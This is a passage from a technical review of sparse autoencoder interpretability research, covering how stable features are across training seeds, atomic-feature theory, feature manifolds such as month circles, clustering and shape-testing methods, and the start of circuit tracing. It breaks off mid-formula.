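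Features have no natural order, so the researchers first had to pair them up. They ran the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Such matches can't arise by chance, because the closest of 32,768 random directions in this model's 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 to a given feature.

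By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features and trained with different seeds, shared 30%. Overlap fell when the SAEs had more features or more of them active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs. Earlier work on smaller L1 SAEs for GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features were shared.

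Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. But a good description is weak evidence that a feature belongs to the model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) note in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can also yield features with plausible descriptions.

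The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2b with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. The share of matching features was 2% after 5 million activations, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already very close to the reference at 25 million. In two of the three example pairs they print, which come from ReLU SAEs, the matched features have the same position in both SAEs' feature lists. That is very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights, so SAEs with different seeds may agree even less.

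Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 to see which features are unstable. Comparing only decoder directions, they found that a feature reappeared on average in about 75% of the other runs. Most features came back almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned substrings, capital letters or punctuation. Deleting stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones.

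Together, the unstable features occupied much the same subspace in every run, so they were not simply noise. Different sets of directions can span the same subspace. For example, (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) are perpendicular and span the same three-dimensional space as the ordinary axes, but none has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any axis. If one SAE learned these directions and another learned the axes, none of their features would match by the 0.7 rule. Bhalla and colleagues point out that different tilings of one manifold could have a similar effect. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also reports that often fewer than half of individual features stay the same across seeds, but that broad groups of related features may be more consistent.

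### Is any list of features complete?

A canonical set of features would be unique and complete, and none of its members would break down into others. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that SAEs don't provide one. They move features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a technique they call stitching. Some of these features can replace ones the smaller SAE already has, but others improve its reconstruction when added, so the smaller SAE was incomplete.

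Training a larger SAE doesn't settle whether features belong to the model or to the autoencoder. Leask and colleagues also trained "meta-SAEs", which treat the decoder directions of one SAE as the data for another. They found that many features of a large SAE were combinations of features from a smaller one. In related work that Chanin and colleagues cite, a feature for Einstein broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task, or looking for canonical units with other methods.

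The reconstruction error is another sign that the lists are incomplete. Chanin and colleagues cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that not all of this error is linearly decomposable, so some of it may not be a sum of directions that an SAE has yet to learn. The tiled circle is an example of how error can have structure. The error there depends on where the point lies on the circle, and is zero at the decoder directions and largest halfway between them.

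### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, accept that SAE features vary but argue that the model could still have a fixed set of true features, which they call atoms. They assume each activation is a sum of at most K of M atoms, with nonnegative strengths. They also assume the atoms' directions are far enough apart that no combination of up to 2K of them nearly cancels out. Two different sets of strengths, each with at most K above zero, differ on at most 2K atoms, so they can't produce the same activation, and the activation therefore determines the strengths.

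Their first theorem is about uniqueness. Suppose every combination of K atoms occurs somewhere, with enough variety in the strengths. Consider another dictionary (a set of directions with a rule for their strengths) that rebuilds every activation exactly and also keeps its directions well separated. It must be the atomic dictionary, apart from the order of its features, if any of these holds:

- it has M features and uses at most K at a time
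- it uses fewer than K at a time
- it has fewer than M features and uses fewer than 2K at a time

A smaller dictionary can therefore be exact only if it sometimes needs at least twice as many active features. To prove this, Peng and colleagues link each atom to the learned directions needed to rebuild it. They show that any group of atoms is linked to at least as many directions as there are atoms in the group. Hall's theorem then implies that each atom can be matched to a different learned direction, so there must be at least M learned directions.

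The theorem doesn't show that atoms exist, and its assumptions exclude some of the disputed cases. For example, the four-direction solution for a circle isn't unique, because it can be rotated by any angle and still reconstruct every point with two active features. The theorem doesn't cover this solution because it contains opposite directions, which cancel.

A real SAE is also too small to hold every atom, and its reconstruction is only approximate. The second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary with m features, K of them active at a time, recovers atom i if its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible and

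pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. The atoms must also sometimes occur without one another, since nothing could separate two that always appear together. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee reaches rarer atoms.

The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common atom has a probability proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of m. Making an SAE a hundred times as large therefore guarantees recovery of only ten times as many atoms. In simulations with known atoms, SAEs recovered far more than the guaranteed number.

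The theory is compatible with much of the instability. Common atoms should appear in every large enough SAE, while the features that vary should come mostly from rarer atoms that the SAE has no room for. Peng and colleagues derive three predictions: many features of a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones, SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets, and large SAEs should recover both broad concepts and the narrower concepts within them.

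The third prediction seems to conflict with absorption. When a child concept occurs only with its parent, the directions are no longer unique. If the parent has strength p and direction a, and the child has strength c and direction b, then for any number λ

p·a + c·b = (p + λc)·a + c·(b − λa)

Setting λ = −1 gives absorption, in which the child's direction takes in the parent's and the parent's strength falls from p to p − c. In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, every strength is 1, so the parent feature turns off whenever the child is present. Peng and colleagues assume that a child can be stronger than its parent, which would make p − c negative. An SAE doesn't allow negative strengths, and the remaining solutions keep each feature active on the same inputs. Their theorem therefore excludes this kind of absorption by assuming that the child can be stronger, and it is not obvious that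 this holds for a concept like "starts with a".

### Do the predictions hold?

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts, and matched features whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

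In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 73% of the Gemini features and 69% of the Nemotron features had a match in every one of the five larger SAEs. These are the highest shares among the three sizes with exact figures. The shares were 59% and 51% at 512 features, and 49% and 39% at 32,768, where only two larger SAEs were available for comparison. More common features were more likely to persist in the larger SAEs, as the theory predicts.

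For Gemini, they also compared SAEs of the same size trained with different seeds. These shared 92% of their features at size 512, 87% at 4,096 and 54% at 32,768. This matches Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger SAEs depend more on the seed, but shows that small ones can be quite stable.

For the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched across collections, compared with at most 15%, and typically about 1%, of PCA axes. One of the five collections contained the other four, so part of the agreement comes from shared texts. PCA is also an easy baseline to beat, because when two axes have nearly equal variance, a small change in the data can rotate them a long way. Even so, a 26% overlap is far more than chance would produce.

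The third test used word prefixes, cities and species, each with broad and narrow categories. The researchers picked the single feature that best detected each category and scored it on held-out examples. The average F1 was highest in the two largest SAEs at every taxonomic level from kingdom to genus.

Peng and colleagues tested embedding models and name residual streams as a natural next step. Their tests also measure agreement between SAEs. Features must agree across SAEs to be atoms, but agreement doesn't prove that the model uses them, because SAEs with the same sparsity rule could all learn the same absorbed feature. Agreement across models would be harder to attribute to the SAEs, since the models' vectors differ. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features matched between the largest SAEs for Gemini and Nemotron, with an activation correlation of at least 0.7.

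### Small-SAE features as mixtures

Peng and colleagues explain splitting by treating features in small SAEs as "molecules", or mixtures of atoms. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "cat" and "dog", and every text about pets concerns either a cat or a dog. If an SAE has only one feature for these texts, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little of the other two, and the feature responds to both animals. With two features, the SAE can learn "pet + cat" and "pet + dog", and neither responds to pets in general. With three, it can give each atom its own feature.

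But the third feature helps only when the strengths vary separately. For example, no multiple of "pet + cat" can match an activation with "pet" at 1 and "cat" at 0.5. If all strengths are equal, two features already rebuild every activation exactly with one active at a time.

The Gemini SAEs follow the same pattern for words that start with "a". For each prefix, the table gives the share of words that the main "starts with a" feature detects.

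| Features in the SAE | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 features, the SAE has separate features for "ab-", "ap-" and "as-", and the main feature misses most of those words. Peng and colleagues used directions from the largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms and found that the "ab-" feature was roughly 0.85 parts "ab-" and 0.36 parts "a", the mixture expected from absorption.

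The dip at intermediate sizes disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest ones, 128 instead of 32 or 64. Overly strict sparsity may therefore cause the problem more than small size does. Chanin and colleagues similarly found more absorption in sparser SAEs. But they also found more absorption at 65,000 features than at 16,000, and concluded that changing the size or sparsity probably wouldn't solve it. Under the molecular account, both sizes could fall in the intermediate range, but testing that would require larger and less sparse SAEs for the same model.

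The account could also explain the clusters of related decoder directions described in earlier sections. If "pet + cat" and "pet + dog" have similar directions because they share an atom, the similarity should fade once "pet" has its own feature. Among the features for prefixes beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 features to 0.008 in the largest SAE. The largest SAE also had twice as many active features, so size alone may not explain the drop.

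### Two readings of the month features

The largest Gemini SAE has twelve features related to months. Peng and colleagues fed the model all 366 dates and kept only the activation strengths of these features, not their directions. A PCA of the strengths still showed a curved structure. They conclude that separate features can trace a manifold simply because their activity is correlated. Bhalla and colleagues favour reading such features as pieces of one manifold that the SAE has cut up.

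We can't tell from the shape alone which reading is right. If each feature responded only to its own month, at a constant strength, all twelve groups of dates would be equally far apart, with no calendar order. An ordered curve requires overlap, as when a date in late January weakly activates the February feature. But Bhalla and colleagues also found smooth, overlapping responses to years in Llama, and took them as signs of a divided manifold.

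The two readings differ on what should happen when the SAE changes. If the months are atoms, the same twelve features should appear in SAEs trained with other seeds or at larger sizes. If they are pieces of a manifold, the boundaries between them could fall anywhere, and a larger SAE might divide the manifold more finely. Ages or temperatures would be a better test than months, because the names of the months could fix the boundaries on either reading.

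An intervention in a language model could distinguish the two readings more directly. A researcher could set an activation halfway between the centres of the January and February clusters, then have the model name a specific date. If the months form one continuous feature that the model uses, it should favour dates around the end of January. If they are separate units, its probability should be split between dates throughout January and dates throughout February, including the middle of each month. The earlier experiment that moved activations from Wednesday to Thursday doesn't settle this, because a gradual shift in probability between two named days fits both readings.

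The angles between decoder directions are a possible third test, although they also depend on the design of the SAE. If the month directions lie evenly around a circle in a plane, neighbouring months have a cosine similarity of 0.87 and opposite months −1. Separate atoms should be closer to orthogonal in a large enough SAE. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) show the dependence on SAE design in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*. For each pair of features, they multiply three quantities: the cosine similarity of the directions, how often the features are active together, and the average product of their strengths when they are. Two features with similar directions that are never active together therefore score 0.

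They trained four kinds of SAE with different encoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M. In the most restricted version, each feature's encoder vector had to equal its decoder direction, with no added constant. Such an encoder can't subtract the contribution of another feature whose direction partly overlaps. In the worked example at the start, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), it would give the first feature an activation of 2.2 instead of 1. Training therefore pushed the directions of features that were often strongly active together towards right angles. When the encoder vectors could differ from the decoder directions, many such pairs had similar directions.

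The model was the same in both cases, so the change in angles came from the autoencoder. The autoencoder could also affect the angles between overlapping month features, which are active together on some dates. Comparing those angles would require keeping the autoencoder's design fixed and changing only its size and the number of active features.

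## How can features that belong to one structure be found?

If an SAE spreads the months over a dozen features, looking at those features one at a time won't reveal a circle. Someone first has to work out which of tens of thousands of features belong together. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, and record which features are active on each token.
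2. Give every pair of features a score for how closely they are linked.
3. Cluster the features, so that strongly linked ones fall into the same group.
4. Project the model's activations onto the flat space that the group's decoder directions span.
5. Inspect the shape of the projected points, usually with PCA.
6. Check on new text that position along the shape tracks the concept, then move activations along it and see whether the output changes as expected.

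Engels and colleagues used a variant of this method to find the circles of days, months and years. They scored pairs of features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which requires no text, and reconstructed activations from each group of features instead of projecting the activations.

Bhalla and colleagues compared these ways of drawing the shape, using three features for days and three for colours. Projection preserved the shape best. For example, suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an activation lies at (0.6, 0.8). If a third feature covers that region and the encoder leaves the second feature at zero, the first two features rebuild only (0.6, 0), but projection still gives (0.6, 0.8). However, projection also keeps anything that unrelated concepts contribute in those two directions.

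### Five scores for a pair of features

Bhalla and colleagues also compared five scores for step 2:

- **Decoder cosine similarity** measures whether two features write in similar directions.
- **Conditional co-activation** is the share of one feature's active tokens on which the other is active too.
- **Pearson correlation** measures whether the strengths of the two features rise and fall together.
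- **Pointwise mutual information (PMI)** is the logarithm of how many times more often the features are active together than they would be if they were independent.
- **Ising coupling** measures the link that remains between two features once the states of all the others are known.

Cosine similarity can miss features that belong together. Two features that capture a circle compactly can be at right angles, which gives them a similarity of 0. Cosine similarity should work better when many features tile a small circle, because neighbouring features then point in similar directions. This may be why it found the calendar circles.

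The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes magnets made of many small parts that each point up or down. Here, each feature i has a state sᵢ, which is 1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives every pattern of states a probability:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over all pairs of features and the second over single features. A high hᵢ means feature i is often active regardless of the other features. Jᵢⱼ is the coupling between features i and j. If it is positive, the two tend to be in the same state, and if negative, each tends to be off when the other is on.

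To see what a coupling measures, hold all the other features fixed and look at the four possible states of one pair. The formula gives

4J = log [ p(both on) × p(both off) / (p(only first on) × p(only second on)) ]

The h terms cancel, so the coupling doesn't depend on how common each feature is. J is zero exactly when the two features are independent given all the others.

A chain of three features shows how this separates direct from indirect links. Suppose features 1 and 2 have a coupling of 1, as do features 2 and 3, while features 1 and 3 have a coupling of zero and every h is zero. Features 1 and 3 still have a correlation of 0.58, because both are coupled to feature 2. Their own coupling is zero because, once the state of feature 2 is known, knowing the state of feature 1 doesn't help predict the state of feature 3.

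The table compares the four co-activation scores on this pair and two others. For simplicity, every active feature has a strength of 1.

| Pair of features | Conditional co-activation | Pearson | PMI | Ising coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, one active on 99% of tokens and one on 1% | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each active on 1% of tokens, never together | 0 | −0.01 | −∞ | strongly negative |
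| Linked only through a third feature | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0 |

Conditional co-activation is misleading for features that are nearly always active, because it links them to every other feature. Pearson correlation can miss features that tile a structure. If one feature covers Monday and another covers Tuesday, the two exclude each other, but their correlation is only slightly negative when both are rare.

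### What the Ising method found

Bhalla and colleagues fitted the model by choosing the couplings that best predict each feature's state from the other features' states, with a penalty on the couplings to limit overfitting. They then ran the Louvain algorithm to find groups of features that are more densely linked to each other than to the rest. They used the absolute value of each coupling, so two features that exclude each other count as linked. They then kept only the groups whose feature strengths vary mainly along a few principal axes.

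The signs of the couplings indicate how the SAE has represented a manifold. In compact capture, the group should be small and its couplings mostly positive. If each feature covers its own region, the couplings should be mostly negative, and in dilution they should be mixed. These patterns aren't always reliable. For example, the four-direction solution for a circle is compact, but its two opposite pairs are never active together, so their couplings are negative. If the circle is usually absent, the other four pairs have positive couplings, and the group has mixed signs, as in dilution.

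The groups recovered from the couplings reproduced all eight kinds of shape in the artificial manifolds described earlier, where the true groups were known. For Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues compared the five scores using the top three features for each of colours, days and temperature. A good score should be high within each set of three and low between sets. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the sets most cleanly, while decoder cosine similarity and Pearson correlation failed. The paper doesn't list PMI as a success or a failure.

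This test is very small, with only nine features and 36 pairs, nine of which belong together. It evidently contained no feature that was active almost everywhere, since conditional co-activation would have performed worse if it had. The choice of features may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If Bhalla and colleagues picked these nine as they did for the restricted R², their method favoured directions that differ from one another and so removed much of the similarity that the cosine score measures.

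They then ran the whole procedure without labels on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 features, about 64 active per token. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, which they already knew about, and found one they had not looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They report no intervention on this last manifold, so its role in the model remains a hypothesis. One could test this by asking people to rate new sentences for imprecision, checking whether the ratings match positions on the manifold, and then moving activations along it to see whether the model describes a measurement as more or less certain.

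At this scale, exclusion between features is hard to measure. The average feature is active on 0.2% of tokens, so two independent features would both be active on only about four tokens in a million. About 2% of such pairs would never be active together in a million tokens. The SAE has 537 million pairs, so more than 10 million of them could look mutually exclusive by chance.

Topics that occur together are a more basic problem. Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model to separate features that share a manifold from features whose concepts tend to appear in the same text. But the model only separates direct links from indirect ones, and two unrelated concepts can have a direct link. In the earlier example where all the French text consisted of contracts, the features for French and for contracts would have a strong positive coupling, though they share no curve or surface. Two features that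 both depend on a topic will also look directly linked if no SAE feature represents that topic, because the model can condition only on other features.

The last check, for a few dominant axes, may instead reject real manifolds. For example, if the features for the twelve months don't overlap, they can vary equally along eleven axes, so no small set of axes dominates. Clustering also puts each feature in a single group, but the features for the last digit of a year suggest that one feature can belong to several parts of a structure, or to several structures. Bhalla and colleagues describe this kind of grouping as a workaround until better autoencoders exist.

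### Testing a shape against its rivals

Even if the features in a group do belong together, someone still has to decide what shape their points form. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups in GPT-2, and a few of that many plots will probably resemble circles by chance. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) choose the shape by measurement instead of by eye in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*.

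Their method, SMDS, starts from activations with known labels, such as dates, and a rule for how far apart two labels should be. It doesn't use an SAE. For a line, the distance between two dates is the difference between them as fractions of a year, so the start of January and late November are 0.9 apart, close to the maximum of 1. For a circle, it is the straight-line distance between two points on the rim. On a circle of radius 1, the same two dates are only 0.62 apart, while the start of January and the start of July are 2 apart.

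SMDS then looks for a linear map W that gives the activations these distances, by minimising

loss = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ²)²

where dᵢⱼ is the intended distance between activations i and j. It evaluates the map on activations left out of the fitting. The measure, called stress, is the squared mismatch between the mapped and intended distances, divided by the sum of the squared intended distances. Tiblias and colleagues compared seven candidates: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and a set of equally spaced clusters.

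Tiblias and colleagues applied this to questions about time in models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt described three people and asked, for example, who was the first to take a bus. Dates usually fitted a circle best, and durations a logarithmic line, on which the step from days to weeks is about as long as the step from months to years. But the labels for durations were also spaced logarithmically, and they acknowledge that this could have produced the result. The best shape also depended on the question. When the prompt contained the same dates but asked who was born in spring, the activations on its last token fitted clusters better than a circle.

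Candidate shapes often had similar scores, where higher is better. For the locations of cities in Llama-3.2-3B, a sphere scored 2.29 and the next-best shape scored 2.12. Tiblias and colleagues had to repeat the fitting on 500 resampled datasets to find a clear best shape for each task. Random labels scored far lower than real ones, at about 0.5 compared with 2.2 to 2.6 for durations. This rules out simple overfitting but doesn't show which shape fits the real labels best.

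The scores may be close partly because W can change the shape. If the activations for twelve months are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), a linear map can place them in any arrangement, such as a circle or a line. New sentences about the same months would land in nearly the same places, so their stress would be low too. Low stress therefore shows that a shape's coordinates can be read off the activations linearly, but the activations themselves may have a different shape. A stricter test would be to leave out whole months when fitting W and check whether they land in the gaps.

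Tiblias and colleagues also added random noise to the activations on the date tokens. Noise in the subspace found by SMDS reduced accuracy even when that subspace had only two dimensions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore uses information in the subspace. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses the circular arrangement, because noise would destroy the information however it was arranged.

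### Counting loops

A topological method can test for a circle without a linear map. It joins every two points that are closer than some distance r, fills in every triangle whose three sides are joined, and counts the separate pieces and the loops as r grows. Twelve months spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1 form a loop once r passes 0.52, and the loop lasts until r reaches 1.73. If the twelve months are instead at right angles to one another, each at distance 1 from the origin, they are all 1.41 apart, so they join all at once and never form a loop, although SMDS could fit a circle to them perfectly.

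Bhalla and colleagues describe how to apply this to an autoencoder whose features are points in activation space, like SpaDE. Suppose the features cover several manifolds to within a distance ε, and different manifolds are at least δ apart, where δ is much larger than ε. If every pair of features less than r apart is then joined, for any r between 2ε and δ − 2ε, each manifold forms a separate piece with its loops and holes intact.

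They don't pursue the method, because such features stand for combinations of concepts and the separate circles would be lost. Topology also doesn't capture lengths or angles, so it can't distinguish a straight line from an arch.

### Autoencoders with subspaces as features

Poor features limit how well they can be grouped after training, so some researchers have the autoencoder learn groups during training. The block-sparse featurizers of Fel and colleagues, described earlier, are one example. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (June 2026) introduces a similar design called SASA and compares it with ordinary SAEs on language models.

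SASA's groups all have the same width, and it keeps the top few for each activation, much as a block-sparse featurizer does. Training minimises

squared reconstruction error + λ · Σ ‖DₖEₖ‖∗

where Eₖ and Dₖ are the encoder and decoder matrices of group k, and DₖEₖ is the combined map from the activation to the group's contribution. The nuclear norm, ‖·‖∗, adds up how much the map stretches along each of its main axes. Penalising it encourages a group to use fewer dimensions than it has available.

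Counting directions gives a reason to use such groups. If a concept fills part of a d-dimensional space and only k features may be active for it, where k is less than d, an SAE needs at least a constant times (1/error)^((d−k)/k) decoder directions. With one active feature, halving the error doubles this bound for a circle (d = 2) but multiplies it by 32 in six dimensions. A single group of six directions can represent the six-dimensional concept without error.

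The researchers also proved that a single group represents the whole concept when the SASA objective is minimized and the penalty is small enough. The proof assumes that only one concept is present and its activations are spread evenly over a sphere. It doesn't cover real activations, where the encoder has to pick out several groups at once.

They trained SASA on GPT-2 with 4,096 groups of six directions and 20 groups active per token. The ordinary SAEs had the same total number of directions and, on average, the same number of active strengths. The table gives SASA's results and the best result among the TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

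| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Mean absorption, first letters | 11.3% | 25.3% |
| Mean absorption, families such as weekdays | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Score of automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

SASA reconstructs activations slightly less accurately, and its features are harder to describe in words. Training it adds little time, since running Mistral-7B to produce the activations took about 25 times as long as the SASA training steps on them.

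The family results partly reflect how the tests are set up. For family absorption, the researchers score a whole SASA group as one unit but each SAE feature separately. To identify the member, they give each SAE up to six features, chosen for how well each detects the whole family. A perfect Monday feature has an F1 of only 0.25 as a detector of days of the week, so this selection favours general features that don't distinguish one day from another. The first-letter test is fairer because it treats individual strengths as the units in every model. Narrowing the groups from six directions to two raised first-letter absorption only to 13.9%, so most of the improvement on this test doesn't depend on wide groups.

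A SASA group also does not always match a single manifold. In Mistral-7B, one group contains the full circle of months, but the researchers found eight groups that respond to month names, compared with 77 features in an ordinary SAE. In GPT-2, a single group covers days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. The nuclear norm also does not fit the width of the groups closely. On artificial data, it reduced the effective number of dimensions only from 7.1 to 4.2 in groups that matched one-dimensional concepts.

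The groups affect the model's output. Removing the month group's subspace from Mistral-7B's activations on prompts where a month came next lowered the probability of a month name from 86% to 41%. On other prompts, adding a vector from that subspace raised the probability from 6% to 79%, while random vectors of the same length left it at about 6%. These experiments link the group to whether the model names a month, but they don't test whether the position on the circle determines which month it names.

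### Bilinear autoencoders

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, use an autoencoder that reconstructs not the activation x but the products of all pairs of its coordinates, which form the matrix xxᵀ. Each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the coordinates, (l · x)(r · x). A combination of these units can be written as xᵀWx, where W is a symmetric matrix whose principal axes give the subspace that the combination responds to. One can therefore find the subspace from the weights, without running any text through the model.

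The combination x₁² + x₂² equals 1 everywhere on a circle of radius 1 in the first two coordinates, and 0 for any activation with no component in that plane. Two units together, one for each square, can therefore detect the whole circle, which an ordinary SAE feature can't do. But the sum is the same for every month, so identifying the month requires projecting the activation onto the plane. The products are also the same for x and −x, so the reconstruction can't distinguish opposite points on the circle.

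An activation with 1,024 coordinates has over a million such products. Dooms and Gauderis avoid computing them by expanding the squared error into

fᵀ(BBᵀ)f − 2fᵀf + ‖x‖⁴

where f is the list of hidden-unit values and each row of B holds one unit's weights on the products. The computing time still grows with the square of the number of hidden units, although memory grows only in proportion to it. A penalty encourages each unit to respond to few inputs, and it depends only on how a unit's values are distributed, so shrinking them all doesn't reduce it.

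In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a bilinear autoencoder on Qwen3.5-0.8B, each in about 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. In the most restricted version, every unit squares a single direction. In the "composite" version, a unit combines about 16 of these on average, and in the third it can combine any number. The less restricted the version, the lower its reconstruction error. The comparison with an ordinary TopK SAE is less direct because that SAE rebuilds x rather than its products, so the researchers had to correct its error to put the two on the same scale.

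Five dimensions captured most of the composite units well. One unit places the word "drug" among coffee, smoking and alcohol, and another separates uses of "in" by whether a time or a place follows. But when Dooms and colleagues removed the limit on combinations, most units used nearly all the available dimensions. The low-dimensional units therefore result from this limit and aren't independent evidence that the model stores concepts in small subspaces.

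Between autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty, individual units agreed by 15 to 50%, while the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same contrast in ordinary SAEs. Dooms and colleagues leave interventions to future work, so it isn't known whether the model uses the shapes found with their units.

### Dividing the whole space

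Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the activation space into subspaces at right angles to each other, without using features. They assume that a model stores variables, such as the current token or the subject of the sentence, and that each variable has one value at a time. Activations projected onto a subspace should then fall on a few lines, one for each value, if the subspace holds a single variable, but spread out over a plane if it mixes two.

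Points spread over fewer dimensions tend to be closer to their nearest neighbours. Among 10,000 points scattered along a line of length 1, the nearest neighbour is typically about 0.00005 away, but in a square with sides of length 1, it is about 0.005 away. Huang and Hahn therefore rotate the space to minimise the average distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour within each subspace. They start with small subspaces and merge two whenever the mutual information between them stays above a threshold.

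They tested the method on GPT-2 with five pieces of information that earlier work had located in the model, such as the previous token or the last two digits of a year. They changed one piece of information in the input, copied the resulting activation into one subspace at a time, and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was. The coefficient is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace has nearly all of it. The average was 0.71 for their method, 0.56 for subspaces made by clustering SAE features, and 0.21 for a random division.

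The gap may overstate the advantage of Huang and Hahn's method over clustered SAE features. They report the settings that scored best on these same tests, and the clustered features had to use the subspace sizes their method had chosen. Before adjusting for subspace size, the clustered features did better on two of the five tests.

They also looked for separate subspaces in models with 1.5 and 2 billion parameters, using prompts that contradict what the model has learned, such as one stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 256-dimensional subspace affected whether the model answered from memory, and a separate 64-dimensional subspace affected whether it copied the answer from the prompt.

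These subspaces are much larger than the two-dimensional plane that contains a circle. To limit computation, Huang and Hahn began with at least 32 dimensions per subspace, so GPT-2's 768 dimensions allow at most 24 subspaces. Each must therefore hold many concepts, and finding a curve within one still requires another method.

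## How are features traced into circuits that produce a behaviour?

To complete "The secretaries near the car" correctly, a language model must score "have" above "has", even though the nearest noun, "car", is singular. It has to represent that "secretaries" is plural, carry this information to the last token, and raise the scores of plural verbs there. Explaining how it does this requires a circuit, which is a set of features or other components, with the causal links between them, that accounts for a behaviour. Knowing which features belong together doesn't supply those links.

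### Estimating a feature's effect on the output

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, traced subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, which has six layers. They trained SAEs on the output of every attention part and every MLP, and on the residual stream after each layer. They then used pairs of inputs that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a measure of the model's choice of verb:

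m = log P("are") − log P("is")

To find a feature's effect, one can run the model on "The teacher", set the feature to the strength it has on "The teachers", and record the change in m. But this takes a separate run for each feature, and the SAEs have nearly 600,000 between them. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate the effect from the slope of m:

effect ≈ (slope of m at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean)

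Here a_clean is the feature's strength on "The teacher" and a_patch is its strength on "The teachers". Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the slopes for all the features at once, so all the estimates together need only two forward runs and one backward run.

The estimate fails when the slope changes between the two strengths. Suppose m contains the term 2 × ReLU(a − 1) and the strength goes from 0 to 3. The true effect is 4, but the slope at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. Averaging the slope over ten strengths (0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3) gives 1.4, and multiplying that by the change of 3 gives an estimate of 4.2. Marks and colleagues found that estimates from a single slope were accurate for most features but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they used the average.

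They kept every feature whose estimated effect passed a threshold, and estimated the links between features in a similar way. The part of each activation that the SAE does not reconstruct can also have an effect, so they included it in the circuit as an "error node".

### Calculating an edge in an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing*, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025, describes the model's computation on a single prompt with an attribution graph. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, and the transcoder's active features become the nodes. An edge is the source feature's direct contribution to the target feature's input, before the target's own nonlinearity:

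edge = a × (Pd · e)

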